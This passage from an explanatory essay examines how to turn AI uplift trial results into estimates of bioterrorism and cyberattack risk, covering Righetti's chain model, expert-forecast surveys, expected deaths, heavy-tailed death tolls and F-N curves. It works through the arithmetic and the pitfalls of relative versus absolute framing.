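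Researchers can report results for several baselines instead of choosing one. Choosing one is difficult even in medicine. The Cochrane abstract *Relatively absolute (one size may not fit all)* notes that trials in the same review often have different baselines, partly because patients differ in how ill they are and trials differ in length. Alonso-Coello, Carrasco-Labra and colleagues (2013), in *A methodological survey of the analysis, reporting and interpretation*, advise reviewers to convert a relative effect into absolute effects for a range of baselines, each matching a group that doctors can easily identify, and to state the time period.

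For Zhang's trial, such a table could look like the one below, which gives the number of people out of 1,000 who would succeed under each assumption.

| Baseline | Without AI | With AI, constant risk ratio | With AI, constant odds ratio (95% interval) | With AI, constant risk difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 1 | 3 | 4 (3 to 7) | 121 |
| 1% | 10 | 34 | 40 (26 to 65) | 130 |
| 5% (as in the trial) | 50 | 170 | 180 (122 to 266) | 170 |
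| 20% | 200 | 680 | 510 (397 to 632) | 320 |
| 40% | 400 | impossible | 735 (637 to 821) | 520 |

The intervals come from putting each end of the odds ratio's published interval through the formula, as Doi and colleagues recommend. The intervals cover only the uncertainty from the trial's limited size. In the first row, the uncertainty about what stays constant is far larger, with predictions from 3 to 121. A report that gave only "4 (3 to 7)" would look much more certain than it should.

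A graph can show the result across a range of baselines. *Non uniform treatment effects* (2019), a set of teaching slides from the University of North Carolina, plots the number needed to treat against the baseline, with a curve for each of several risk ratios. With a risk ratio of 3, 50 people must be treated to get one extra success at a baseline of 1%, and 250 people at a baseline of 0.2%.

Officials can also start with the decision and work out which baselines would justify it. Suppose they would pay for a safeguard if AI added at least 10 successes per 1,000 people in some low-skilled group. AI would reach that threshold at baselines above about 0.4% if the risk ratio stayed constant at 3.4, and above about 0.3% if the odds ratio stayed constant at 4.16. If the risk difference stayed constant at 12 points, AI would reach it even at a baseline close to zero. Two experts who put the baseline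 at 1% and 10% would therefore reach the same decision under any of the three assumptions.

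## From task success to the probability of an attack

If AI enables more people to make a weapon, the risk of an attack rises only if some of those people would use it, and no uplift trial measures that. To estimate the probability of an attack, analysts therefore use a chain model, in which they divide the attack into steps, estimate a number for each step and multiply the numbers. A trial can supply one of these numbers, and the rest come from population statistics, past attacks and expert judgement.

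### Five numbers for a lone attacker

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates the yearly chance that one person or a group of up to five deliberately starts an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. Righetti works at GovAI, a non-profit that researches AI policy.

He starts with the number of people who could afford the equipment. He multiplies this by the share who could make a virus in a working laboratory, the share of those who would also overcome the practical obstacles outside it (the operational step), the share who would try in a given year, and the chance that an attempt causes an epidemic. He does this separately for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, and everyone else.

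The table gives his central estimates. Where there are two figures, the second applies in his main AI scenario.

| Step | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make the virus | 20%, then 40% | 1%, then 11% | 0.1%, then 1% |
| Succeed operationally | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03, then 0.06 | 0.01, then 0.02 |
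| Attempt causes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The operational row in Righetti's summary tables appears to give the share of people who succeed, although the tables label it as the share who "would still be caught or stopped". His text defines the number as a success rate, and he says he gave PhDs a higher figure than beginners because they seem better able to overcome the obstacles. Under the tables' label, PhDs would fail more often than beginners. The arithmetic also fits a success rate, since he multiplies 33,000 capable PhDs by 65% to get the 22,000 he uses in the next step. His figure for graduates is 26% in most of the tables, 33% in one and 50% in the text, and 26% comes closest to reproducing his results.

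For science graduates without AI, 20 million × 1% × 26% gives 52,000 people who could carry out an attack. At 0.03 attempts per million people each year, the yearly chance of an attempt is 0.16%. One attempt in five would cause an epidemic, so the yearly chance of an epidemic is about 0.03%. The same calculation gives 0.12% for PhDs and 0.01% for everyone else. The total for the three groups is 0.16%, close to the 0.15% that Righetti reports.

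PhDs make up less than a thousandth of the people in this model but about three-quarters of the risk.

### An elevenfold gain in the laboratory

In Righetti's main scenario, a future AI system passes two tests. In a three-month trial, it raises the share of science graduates who can produce an influenza virus by 10 percentage points. It also helps graduates write attack plans that a panel of judges rates as satisfactory. He assumes nobody adds new safeguards in response.

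Only the graduates' laboratory success rate comes directly from the imagined trial. Righetti assumes that an AI this capable would also double the PhDs' success rate and raise everyone else's tenfold. He doubles the share of graduates and others who would try, because people who know that AI has improved their chances may be more willing. He leaves operational success unchanged because he reasons that the AI's help with planning would be roughly offset by the lower average ability of people who needed AI to succeed in the laboratory.

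The ranges in brackets below are 90% intervals from his simulations.

| Outcome | Without the AI | With the AI | Ratio | Absolute change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Graduates who could make the virus | 1% | 11% | 11 | +10 percentage points |
| People able to carry out an attack | 89,000 (23,000 to 405,000) | 981,000 (206,000 to 4.87 million) | 11 | +892,000 |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15% to 12.75%) | 7 | +0.9 percentage points |

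A writer could accurately quote any of these rows. "Almost 900,000 more people could start an epidemic" is probably the most frightening version, but nearly all of those people would never consider it. Righetti's estimates imply that about 1 in 20 million people able to attack would try in any one year.

The large overlap between the intervals for the yearly chance doesn't mean the AI in this scenario might make no difference, because much of the uncertainty affects both figures in the same way. If a tenth as many people in every group were willing to try, both probabilities would be a tenth as high. The ratio would still be 7, but the difference would fall from 0.9 to 0.09 percentage points.

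Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their median estimate of the yearly chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) to 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%), a sixfold increase of 0.5 percentage points. Among the six experts alone, the estimate tripled from 0.2% to 0.6%. They also expected the number of people able to carry out an attack to rise less than fivefold, from 75,000 to 350,000.

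Righetti says the reviewers' estimates mostly matched his own. That is fair given how wide all the intervals are, but the experts' multiple is less than half of his. The reviewers had also read a draft of his reasoning and estimates, which probably drew them towards his numbers. He acknowledges that giving them more information has this drawback.

### Why the multiple shrinks

If AI makes graduates 11 times as likely to succeed in the laboratory and changes nothing else, an epidemic started by a graduate becomes 11 times as likely, however many steps follow. A gain in percentage points shrinks with each later step, because it is multiplied by that step's chance of success. If only 26% of those who succeed in the laboratory also succeed operationally, a gain of 10 points in the laboratory becomes a gain of 2.6 points.

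The multiple falls from 11 to 7 because the total risk includes other people, whom AI helps less. Call each group's baseline risk b and the ratio by which AI multiplies it r. For small probabilities, the total risk is roughly the sum of the groups' risks, so

overall ratio = (b₁r₁ + b₂r₂ + b₃r₃) ÷ (b₁ + b₂ + b₃).

This is the average of the groups' ratios, with each group weighted by its share of the baseline risk.

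Righetti puts the yearly likelihood of an attack at 0.35% for PhDs, 0.1% for graduates and 0.05% for others, so their shares of the risk are 70%, 20% and 10%. AI doubles the PhDs' risk. The graduates' risk rises 22-fold, because they are 11 times as likely to succeed and twice as likely to try. For the others, the ratio is 10 × 2, or 20. The overall ratio is then

0.7 × 2 + 0.2 × 22 + 0.1 × 20 = 7.8.

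That is near the reported sevenfold rise. (The central estimates in the first table give slightly different shares and a ratio of 7.0.) The number of people able to attack rises 11-fold because that count gives everyone equal weight, and most of the newly able people do not have PhDs.

If AI improved only the graduates' laboratory success, the same formula would give an overall ratio of 0.7 + 0.2 × 11 + 0.1, or 3.0. Adding the laboratory help to the other two groups raises it to 4.6, and having more people try raises it to 7.8. The elevenfold trial result alone would therefore only triple the risk. The rest of the increase depends on Righetti's assumptions about people outside the trial and about how willing people are to attack.

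The assumption about willingness matters because greater willingness multiplies the other gains. Righetti finds that raising graduates' success and willingness together increases the risk far more than raising either alone, and he warns that ignoring such interactions could lead to a large underestimate. The doubling is a guess, though. People seem more likely to attempt something that has become easier, but he also notes that COVID-19 doesn't appear to have made ISIS or al-Qaeda think more about biological weapons.

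The overall ratio also depends on how dangerous the experts already are. Suppose PhDs were no more likely to try than graduates, instead of ten times as likely. Their share of the baseline risk would fall from 70% to 19%, and the overall ratio would rise from 7.8 to almost 18. But the amount AI adds to the yearly chance of an attack would fall slightly, from 3.4 to 3.1 percentage points. The PhDs' willingness hardly affects this absolute change because most of the added risk comes from the other groups.

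Even the graduates' elevenfold gain depends on assuming a constant risk difference. Righetti defines the trial result as a gain of 10 percentage points and adds it to his own baseline of 1%. A trial in which success rose from 5% to 15% would also show a 10-point gain, but its risk ratio would be 3. Applying that ratio to his baseline gives 3%, not 11%. If nothing else changed, the overall risk would then rise by 40% instead of tripling.

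Attackers may also give up sooner than trial volunteers. Righetti estimates that only about a third of those who put in one month of work would continue for three. If so, a three-month trial in which most volunteers stay to the end could overstate how many would-be attackers succeed because of AI.

### Why the medians don't add up

Righetti's three attack likelihoods add up to 0.5% a year, but he gives the combined likelihood as 1% (0.1% to 8%). These figures may be consistent because they are medians, values he thinks are as likely to be too low as too high. The medians of uncertain quantities generally don't add up to the median of their total.

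Each of his ranges extends much further above the median than below it. For PhDs, the median is 0.35% and the range is 0.02% to 6%. The total is high if any one of the three groups is much more dangerous than its median estimate, so the median of the total is higher than the sum of the medians.

Multiplying medians can also give the wrong answer, except for distributions with certain shapes. Righetti avoids both problems by simulation. He draws a random value for every uncertain number, works through the chain, repeats this 100,000 times and takes the median of the results. Multiplying the rounded figures in his tables should give answers close to his, but not identical. For example, 20% of the combined 1% likelihood is 0.2%, while he reports a 0.15% chance of an epidemic. Rounding probably explains much of that gap.

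### The survey behind "5 times more likely"

The Forecasting Research Institute asked for the final probability directly, surveying 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters between December 2024 and February 2025. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) report in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* that the median expert estimated a 0.3% yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people.

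The experts then gave new estimates for a series of imagined AI test results. In one, AI matched the best of several teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, the practical laboratory questions that Zhang and colleagues later gave to novices. The median estimate for this result rose to 1.5%. The institute's memo, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, says the estimates were for 2028 and assumed that AI achieved the result in the first quarter of 2026.

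The survey doesn't independently confirm Righetti's model, because he co-wrote the survey paper and used its answers in several of his estimates. The model and the survey also count different outcomes. The model has a lower death threshold, 10,000, but includes only epidemics that lone actors cause deliberately.

Here are several ways to state the survey's result.

| Wording | Without the AI result | With it | Change |
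| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly chance | 0.3% | 1.5% | 5 times as likely, or +1.2 percentage points |
| Out of 1,000 possible versions of 2028 | 3 | 15 | 12 more with an epidemic |
| Chance over ten years | 3% | 14% | 4.7 times as likely, or +11 percentage points |
| Chance of a year without such an epidemic | 99.7% | 98.5% | −1.2 percentage points |

"Five times as likely" shows that the experts thought AI could matter more than every other cause of human-made epidemics combined, since four-fifths of the new risk would come with the AI result. But readers can't tell from it whether the new risk is large. "1.2 percentage points" gives a better idea of the size, but it is easy to dismiss as negligible, even though the epidemic would kill at least 100,000 people. The counts show both the starting risk and the increase, and make it obvious that the experts expected no such epidemic in 985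 of the 1,000 versions of 2028. The ten-year figures suit readers planning a decade ahead, such as an official deciding whether to build a vaccine factory.

TIME's headline, "Today's AI Could Make Pandemics 5 Times More Likely, Experts Predict", gave the multiple without the baseline. The print version, TIME's *In the Loop* (2025), opened with the same multiple. In its newsletter on the day the study came out, TIME reported that the risk would rise "fivefold, to 1.5% per year" from a baseline of 0.3%.

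The headline also leaves out "human-caused", which the story's first sentence includes, so its claim covers natural pandemics too. Suppose natural epidemics of this size have a 3% chance of starting each year. The chance of any such epidemic, natural or human-caused, would then rise by 36%, from about 3.3% to 4.5%, so pandemics in general would be nowhere near five times as likely.

A less obvious problem is that TIME turned a conditional forecast into a claim that human-caused pandemics may now be five times as likely as a year earlier. It had a reason to do so. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that, after the survey, the institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model could already match a top team of virologists on the test. Most participants had expected this to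 happen after 2030. If AI has met the forecast's condition, replacing 0.3% with 1.5% seems natural.

That step works only if the experts would keep their forecasts after learning how AI had met the condition. They might decide that the test was easier, or less relevant to laboratory work, than they had thought. The conditional forecast may also reflect more than the effect of good answers on this test, because someone told to imagine that AI had matched the virologists by early 2026 could infer that AI was advancing quickly in general and would have other dangerous abilities by 2028.

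Forecasters in the institute's next survey, which it ran after o3's result, also put the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 at a median of 0.3%, not 1.5%. They were a different panel, and the definition of an outbreak was slightly broader, so the two surveys aren't directly comparable. But the result is some evidence against treating 1.5% as experts' view of the risk once AI had passed the test.

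A median forecast can also rise when most forecasters haven't changed their minds. Three forecasters might start at 0.1%, 0.3% and 2%. If the lowest moves to 1.5% after hearing about the AI result and the other two don't change their forecasts, the median rises from 0.3% to 1.5%. That is a fivefold increase, although two of the three think the AI result makes no difference. The real survey was probably less extreme, but the two medians alone don't show how much a typical expert's forecast changed.

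The choice of scale also affects how effective safeguards appear. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza, the experts' median estimate was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also adopted measures against jailbreaks (ways of getting around a model's safeguards) and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. That is a reduction of 68%, or 0.85 percentage points, and it removes about nine-tenths of the increase from the 0.3% baseline. The institute describes 0.4% as close to the baseline, and it is only 0.1 percentage points higher, though that is a relative increase of a third.

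### One year, ten years or a century

The ten-year figures come from a standard formula. If the chance of an event is p each year and the years are independent, the chance of at least one event in n years is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Yearly probabilities of 0.3% and 1.5% become 3.0% and 14.0% over ten years, 14% and 53% over fifty years, and 26% and 78% over a century. The ratio between them falls from 5 for a single year to 3.8 over fifty years and 3 over a century, because the larger probability gets closer to 100%. The difference grows from 1.2 percentage points for a single year to 52 over a century. A writer can therefore make the same pair of yearly forecasts look worse in absolute terms and milder in relative terms by choosing a longer period.

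The calculation assumes that the yearly chance stays the same, but the institute asked only about 2028. Experts might expect the risk to grow as AI improves or shrink as safeguards improve. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) shows that such changes can be large. It converts multi-year forecasts into average yearly risks of pandemics that kill more than 1% of humanity. The domain experts' forecasts imply that the yearly risk from genetically engineered pathogens will be nearly twice as high in 2030–2050 as in 2023–2030, an increase of 0.17 percentage points. The increase for other pathogens is 0.07 points, or 50%. The forecasts also imply that the yearly risk from engineered pathogens will fall after 2050, so extending any one year's figure to a century would misrepresent what these forecasters believe.

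Readers also need to know what period each forecast covers before they can compare them. Righetti cites a 2005 survey in which experts estimated a 50% chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years. At a constant rate, that is about 13% a year, which is still far above 0.3%, but the survey covered a much broader range of attacks.

### What a fivefold trial result would mean

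In the institute's 2026 survey, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues connect an actual uplift trial to the risk of an outbreak. They asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists about the eight-week laboratory trial by Hong's team. An outbreak counted if it killed at least 100,000 people or caused $1 trillion in damage, whether it came from an attack or an accidental release.

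The forecasters imagined that researchers repeated the trial in 2026 with newer models. If 25% of the AI group completed the three central tasks, compared with 5% of the internet group, the median chance of an outbreak in 2028 was 0.7%. It was 0.3% if only 5% of the AI group succeeded. A fivefold gain in the laboratory, or 20 percentage points, thus became a rise of about 2.3 times, or 0.4 points, in the chance of an outbreak. (Parry and colleagues round this to twofold.)

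If half of the AI group succeeded, the median forecast was 1.3%. Across the three forecasts, the chance of an outbreak rises almost linearly, by about 0.2 percentage points for each extra 10 percentage points of task success.

The formula for combining groups could explain the smaller multiple. If novices' success affected a third of the baseline risk and the other two-thirds stayed the same, a fivefold gain would give an overall ratio of ⅓ × 5 + ⅔, or 2.3. A tenfold gain would give 4.0, close to the 4.3 that the forecasts imply. Much of the baseline plausibly wouldn't change, because it includes laboratory accidents and attackers who already have the skills. This is only an interpretation, since the forecasters didn't report dividing the risk this way.

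### How far to trust the forecasts

If 2028 passes without a large human-caused epidemic, forecasters who said 0.3% and those who said 1.5% will look about equally right.

The forecasters' other predictions provide some evidence about their judgement. In the first survey, most participants predicted that AI would match top virologists on a written test years later than it did. In the second, most overestimated how much AI would help people in a laboratory. The median prediction was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the central tasks, but the actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. These errors run in opposite directions, so there is no obvious correction to apply to the forecasts of epidemics.

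Expertise in virology didn't seem to make the predictions more accurate. The virologists' median predictions were 30% without AI and 40% with it, while the superforecasters' were 8% and 16%. The superforecasters were closer to both actual success rates. They expected a larger relative increase than the virologists did but a smaller gain in percentage points, so which group expected more uplift depends on the measure used.

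After learning the trial's results, 26 of the 65 people who answered a follow-up survey lowered their forecast of an outbreak, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it. The median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, a drop of a third, or 0.1 percentage points, after a result much weaker than most of them had expected. Many of them evidently thought the outbreak risk depended mostly on other things.

The forecasters' disagreement was far larger than any of these changes. In the first round, the middle half of the forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The range narrowed in the follow-up, when participants could see the trial's results and one another's forecasts. Some of the narrowing may reflect better information, and some may come from people moving towards the group. The 15 people who had predicted the trial most accurately gave a lower median than the full panel, 0.18% at first and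 0.10% afterwards, but their accuracy about a laboratory trial doesn't show that they are right about terrorism.

Researchers can make such judgements more careful. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a process in which experts answer practice questions, get advice on forecasting, and then estimate an interval for each number in a risk model. Superforecasters question the experts' reasons, and language models serve as simulated experts. This process should catch misread questions and careless arithmetic, but it can't replace missing data on attackers.

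Those data are especially poor for the share of people who would try. Righetti gives the example of ricin, a poison. Public records show about eight incidents in the United States this century, or roughly one every three years, but some experts he consulted felt strongly that more than ten people a year there intend to use it. That would be at least 30 times the public figure. If the records missed attempts to start epidemics to the same degree in every group, his yearly chance would rise from 0.15% to about 4.5%, and AI would add far more than 0.9 percentage points. The sevenfold ratio would change much less. Governments with unpublished records of foiled plots may narrow this uncertainty more than outside researchers could.

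## Expected deaths as a measure of uplift

The probability of an attack doesn't reflect whether the resulting epidemic would kill 10,000 people or 10 million. To calculate expected deaths, analysts also estimate how many people each epidemic would kill. Including deaths makes the estimate more useful for some decisions, but also much more uncertain.

### Adding severity

Righetti's model gives the yearly chance that a lone attacker starts an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. Nobody has ever deliberately caused such an epidemic, so he bases the likely death toll on natural epidemics. His central estimate is 2.5 million deaths, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million. A deliberate epidemic could be milder than a natural one if attackers choose whatever is easiest to make, but people trying to do harm are less likely to cause a very small epidemic.

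The last column below gives his expected deaths per year, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| Scenario | Yearly chance of an epidemic | Deaths if one happens | Expected deaths per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without the AI | 0.15% | 2.5 million | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) |
| AI helps with laboratory work and planning | 1.05% | 2.5 million | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |
| AI also helps find new agents | 1.3% | 10 million | 52,000 (4,000 to 985,000) |

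Between the second row and the third, the chance of an epidemic rises by about a quarter while expected deaths nearly quadruple, so an official who looked only at the probability would miss most of the added danger.

Righetti says in his abstract that help with laboratory work and planning would cause 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, but he gives the figure as 14,000 in his key findings. The 14,000 is the total number of expected deaths a year with the AI. Subtracting the model's baseline of 2,000 gives the increase of 12,000, and only the increase measures uplift. The mix-up matters little here because the baseline is small. If the AI had raised expected deaths from 10,000 to 14,000, reporting the total as the increase would have overstated its effect by a factor of 3.5.

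An increase also needs a stated starting point. An AI that helps find new agents adds 50,000 expected deaths compared with no AI, but 38,000 compared with an AI that helps only with laboratory work and planning.

### From deaths to dollars

Righetti converts the 12,000 additional deaths to about $100 billion a year ($105 billion before rounding) by multiplying them by $8.75 million, a US government figure for the value of a statistical life. That value is roughly what society would pay to prevent one death.

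Most victims of a global epidemic would live outside the United States, and Righetti's appendix lists lower values that researchers have used for deaths worldwide, from $1.3 million to $3 million per death. At those values, the same 12,000 deaths come to between $16 billion and $36 billion. The choice of value alone therefore changes the result more than sixfold. Righetti puts economic damage at about $0.57 million per death, which would add only $7 billion.

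### Means, medians and heavy tails

Righetti gave his reviewers a simple example of how a small chance of disaster can dominate an average. Suppose an epidemic has a 50% chance of killing 10,000 people, a 40% chance of killing 100,000 and a 10% chance of killing 10 million. The mean, or average, death toll is

0.5 × 10,000 + 0.4 × 100,000 + 0.1 × 10,000,000 = 1,045,000.

(He prints 1.4 million, which seems to be an error.) About 96% of the mean comes from the one-in-ten disaster, and the other 90% of epidemics would each kill less than a tenth of the mean. The median would not reflect the disaster.

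A distribution has a heavy tail when very large outcomes are rare but common enough to have a big effect on the mean. Natural epidemics seem to follow a Pareto distribution, at least up to about a million deaths. In a Pareto distribution, the chance of exceeding a given death toll falls by the same factor each time the toll grows tenfold. If that factor is ten, epidemics that kill 10 million to 100 million people contribute as much to the mean as those that kill 10,000 to 100,000. If the factor is smaller than ten, the largest epidemics contribute the most, although hardly any have happened.

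Most of the sources that Righetti compares imply an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths per epidemic. Leaving out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers this to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. The forecasters he consulted, especially the subject experts, thought that human-caused epidemics that large were far less likely than the historical data suggest. If they are right, his figure of 2.5 million is probably too high, and expected deaths would fall in proportion.

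However, his headline figures of 2,000 expected deaths a year, and 14,000 in the main AI scenario, may be too low for a different reason. Multiplying a 0.15% chance by 2.5 million deaths gives 3,750 expected deaths a year, and the same calculation for the main AI scenario gives about 26,000. The headline figures, like his probabilities, are probably medians of his simulation runs. An expected value is the mean of the runs, which is higher than the median here because of the runs in the upper tail.

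The published intervals allow a rough estimate of that mean. If the results follow a log-normal distribution (one whose logarithms form a bell curve), the means are about 8,000 deaths a year without the AI and 58,000 with it. Using means instead of medians would roughly quadruple the increase, from 12,000 deaths a year to about 50,000, and its cost, from $100 billion to over $400 billion. The ratio of deaths with the AI to deaths without it would still be about seven.

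### Why "12,000 a year" fits almost no year

In Righetti's main AI scenario, an epidemic of this kind would occur in about one year in 100. It would kill at least 10,000 people, and quite possibly millions. Only an epidemic that barely met the model's definition would kill about 12,000. A health service that prepared for 12,000 extra deaths every year would not need those preparations in nearly every year, and would be overwhelmed when an epidemic came.

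Very different risks can also have similar expected deaths. Righetti calculates that an extra 0.5 percentage points in the yearly chance of an outbreak that kills 300,000 people adds 1,500 expected deaths a year. Fifteen attacks a year that each kill 100 people would add the same number. A government would soon notice the smaller attacks and could check the estimate against recorded deaths, but it would wait 200 years on average for the outbreak.

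### Expected losses from cyberattacks

An expected loss is closer to a typical year's loss when the losses come from many separate events. US residents and businesses made 859,532 complaints of internet crime to the FBI in 2024, with reported losses of $16.6 billion, and across that many cases random variation partly averages out. Modellers also have some patchy data on real incidents. *A Framework to Quantify the Probability of Future Cyber Loss Events* (2026) describes the cost of cyber incidents as widely studied but their likelihood as still largely a matter of qualitative judgement.

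Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) made an early attempt to connect AI test results to cyber risk, but covered only one step of an attack. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, they asked security experts how likely a criminal group was to create and deploy working malware against a large company. The baseline was 25%. The experts estimated 30% to 35% with the AI models of early 2025, and 40% to 65% with a model that could solve even the hardest tasks in a set of hacking puzzles. If nothing else changed, expected losses from such attacks would rise by 20% to 40% with the early 2025 models. The study did not estimate the size of those losses.

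In a larger project, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine kinds of attack, from phishing to espionage. For each, they multiplied together the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage per success. They report the main results as multiples of the baseline loss, so readers need the baseline to know how much money is involved.

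Expected losses rose with the AI of late 2025 in seven of the nine models and fell in the other two. Part of the fall appears to be an artefact of how the estimates were made. Murray and colleagues used language models to simulate experts for most of the estimates, and the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had. Removing the chance of a very large loss lowers the mean, even if the typical attack is just as damaging. In the one model that human experts also assessed, their estimates of the increase in risk were sometimes more than ten times those of the simulated experts.

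Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year in losses to a worldwide baseline of $500 billion, an increase of about 14%. The baseline could plausibly be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion, which would put the added loss between about $14 billion and $136 billion. The percentage stays the same because the researchers assumed it. They describe their inputs as illustrative.

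Their figure also leaves out any help AI gives defenders. About 73% of the added loss comes from common crimes such as phishing and basic malware, where they think AI defences are strongest. If defenders used AI to prevent three-quarters of that 73%, the total would fall to $30.7 billion.

Anterola and colleagues favour expected harm as a common measure for cyber and biological misuse, but they give no estimate of expected deaths from biological misuse because they consider the evidence too limited.

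### The case for counting expected deaths

Expected deaths let officials compare AI misuse with risks that would kill far more or far fewer people. Righetti gave his reviewers several reference points, including a 1% yearly chance of a natural pandemic on the scale of COVID-19, with 30 million deaths. That amounts to 300,000 expected deaths a year. His main AI scenario adds only 12,000, even though it raises the yearly chance of a deliberate epidemic by 0.9 percentage points, nearly the same as the chance of the natural pandemic.

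Expected deaths can also be compared with the cost of safeguards. Suppose a safeguard costs $100 million a year. If preventing a death is valued at $8.75 million, the safeguard is worth its cost when it prevents about 12 expected deaths a year, a thousandth of the increase in Righetti's main scenario. The safeguard could still be worth its cost if that increase were overestimated by a factor of 100. A very rough estimate is enough for a decision like this, but not for choosing between two safeguards with similar benefits.

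An official who rejects the safeguard as too expensive without estimating deaths has still implicitly decided that it would prevent fewer than 12 expected deaths or that preventing each death is worth less than $8.75 million.

### Objections

One objection is that expected deaths can suggest more precision than the evidence supports. Righetti's reviewers became less certain as the estimates moved closer to deaths. Their ranges spanned a factor of about 10 for the number of people able to attack, 100 for the chance of an epidemic and 1,000 for expected deaths. An official therefore has to choose between a fairly well-supported number that measures harm only indirectly and a poorly supported one that measures it directly.

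The reviewers' central estimates also differ from Righetti's more than they first seem to. Among the six subject experts, the median estimate of the chance of an epidemic tripled in the main AI scenario, but median expected deaths rose only from 5,000 to 7,000, an increase one sixth the size of Righetti's. Medians of separate answers don't have to move together, and with six people one unusual answer could matter a lot. A better explanation may be that some reviewers expected biology PhDs to cause much deadlier epidemics than less skilled attackers would, whereas Righetti uses the same death toll for all attackers. If most of the attackers AI adds are less skilled, expected deaths should rise by a smaller multiple than the probability of an epidemic.

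Similar models can also lead to opposite conclusions. Righetti cites Matthew Bunn and John Mueller, who both estimated the risk of nuclear terrorism by multiplying the probabilities of a chain of steps, but disagreed sharply about how large it was.

The US government has tried to quantify bioterrorism risk on a much larger scale. In 2006 the Department of Homeland Security completed an assessment that estimated the likelihood and consequences of millions of possible attacks, according to Fox News' *terrorism risk review outdated before release*. The department paid $450,000 for an outside review, the National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008). The review found mathematical and statistical mistakes that had corrupted the results, needlessly complicated probability models, and far more detail than the data could support. The review committee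 also objected that the assessment did not treat terrorists as intelligent opponents, and it concluded that the government should discard the 2006 results.

The Department of Homeland Security replied that comments on the scope and presentation of its assessments were "far afield" from the committee's task of reviewing their methods. It added that many of the main recommendations had barely changed since an interim report. It attached supporting documents, including a poll of risk analysts, a review of probability models for intelligent attackers and a paper on "alleged" mathematical errors. The department publicly promised to adopt all credible, substantiated and actionable recommendations in future assessments.

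Mistakes and needless complexity can be fixed, and both are easier to spot in a model with six inputs, like Righetti's. Intelligent opponents are a harder problem because they can change their plans. Suppose a safeguard on one AI model would block half of all attempts. If attackers never changed their plans, expected deaths would halve. If half of the blocked attackers switched to another AI model that worked just as well, expected deaths would fall by only a quarter, and a calculation with fixed probabilities would overstate the benefit by a factor of two.

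The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a US advocacy group, raised a related objection to the government's approach. It quoted a senior intelligence official who told Congress in 2006 that the key questions are about what real adversaries want and can do, and that focusing on technology alone encourages speculation about "nightmare scenarios". By this reasoning, it would be a mistake to multiply a well-measured laboratory result on AI uplift by a guess about attackers and then treat the product as if all of it had been measured. But the objection also applies to attack probabilities, which rely on the same guess.

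### How people respond to large death tolls

In an expected death toll, the hundred-thousandth death counts as much as the first, but people generally react to it less. In a 1997 study of what they called psychophysical numbing, David Fetherstonhaugh, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people how many lives a medical research institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 for a disease that killed 15,000 people a year and 100,000 for one that killed 290,000. In another experiment, people thought saving 4,500 lives in a refugee camp was more worthwhile if the camp held 11,000 people than if it held 250,000.

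Officials might therefore react to 52,000 expected deaths much as they do to 14,000, and might be less moved by either once they hear how many people die in natural pandemics. The experiments were about lives that a grant or an aid programme would save, whereas expected deaths are an average that includes many years in which nobody dies, so the effect may differ. If the effect is similar, the comparisons that make expected deaths useful could also make a serious risk feel small.

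### A curve instead of a single number

Engineers who assess chemical plants and dams often draw an F-N curve, which plots the yearly frequency (F) of accidents that kill at least N people, instead of reducing the risk to one number. Murray and colleagues similarly note that, for cyberattacks, decision-makers may prefer the probability that harm exceeds a certain threshold rather than an expected loss.

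The table below gives three points on such a curve. It combines Righetti's yearly chances of an epidemic with the invented death tolls from his example for reviewers (10,000, 100,000 or 10 million).

| Size of epidemic | Yearly chance without the AI | Yearly chance with the AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least 10,000 deaths | 0.15% (1 in 670) | 1.05% (1 in 95) |
| At least 100,000 deaths | 0.075% (1 in 1,300) | 0.525% (1 in 190) |
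| At least 10 million deaths | 0.015% (1 in 6,700) | 0.105% (1 in 950) |

The AI multiplies the chance by seven in every row, but the absolute increase falls from 0.9 to 0.09 percentage points. Readers can also see that most years pass without an epidemic, which they couldn't tell from an expected death toll.

The curve still contains the expected deaths, which equal the area under it when both axes have ordinary scales. Without the AI, the area is

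10,000 × 0.15% + 90,000 × 0.075% + 9,900,000 × 0.015% ≈ 1,570 deaths a year.

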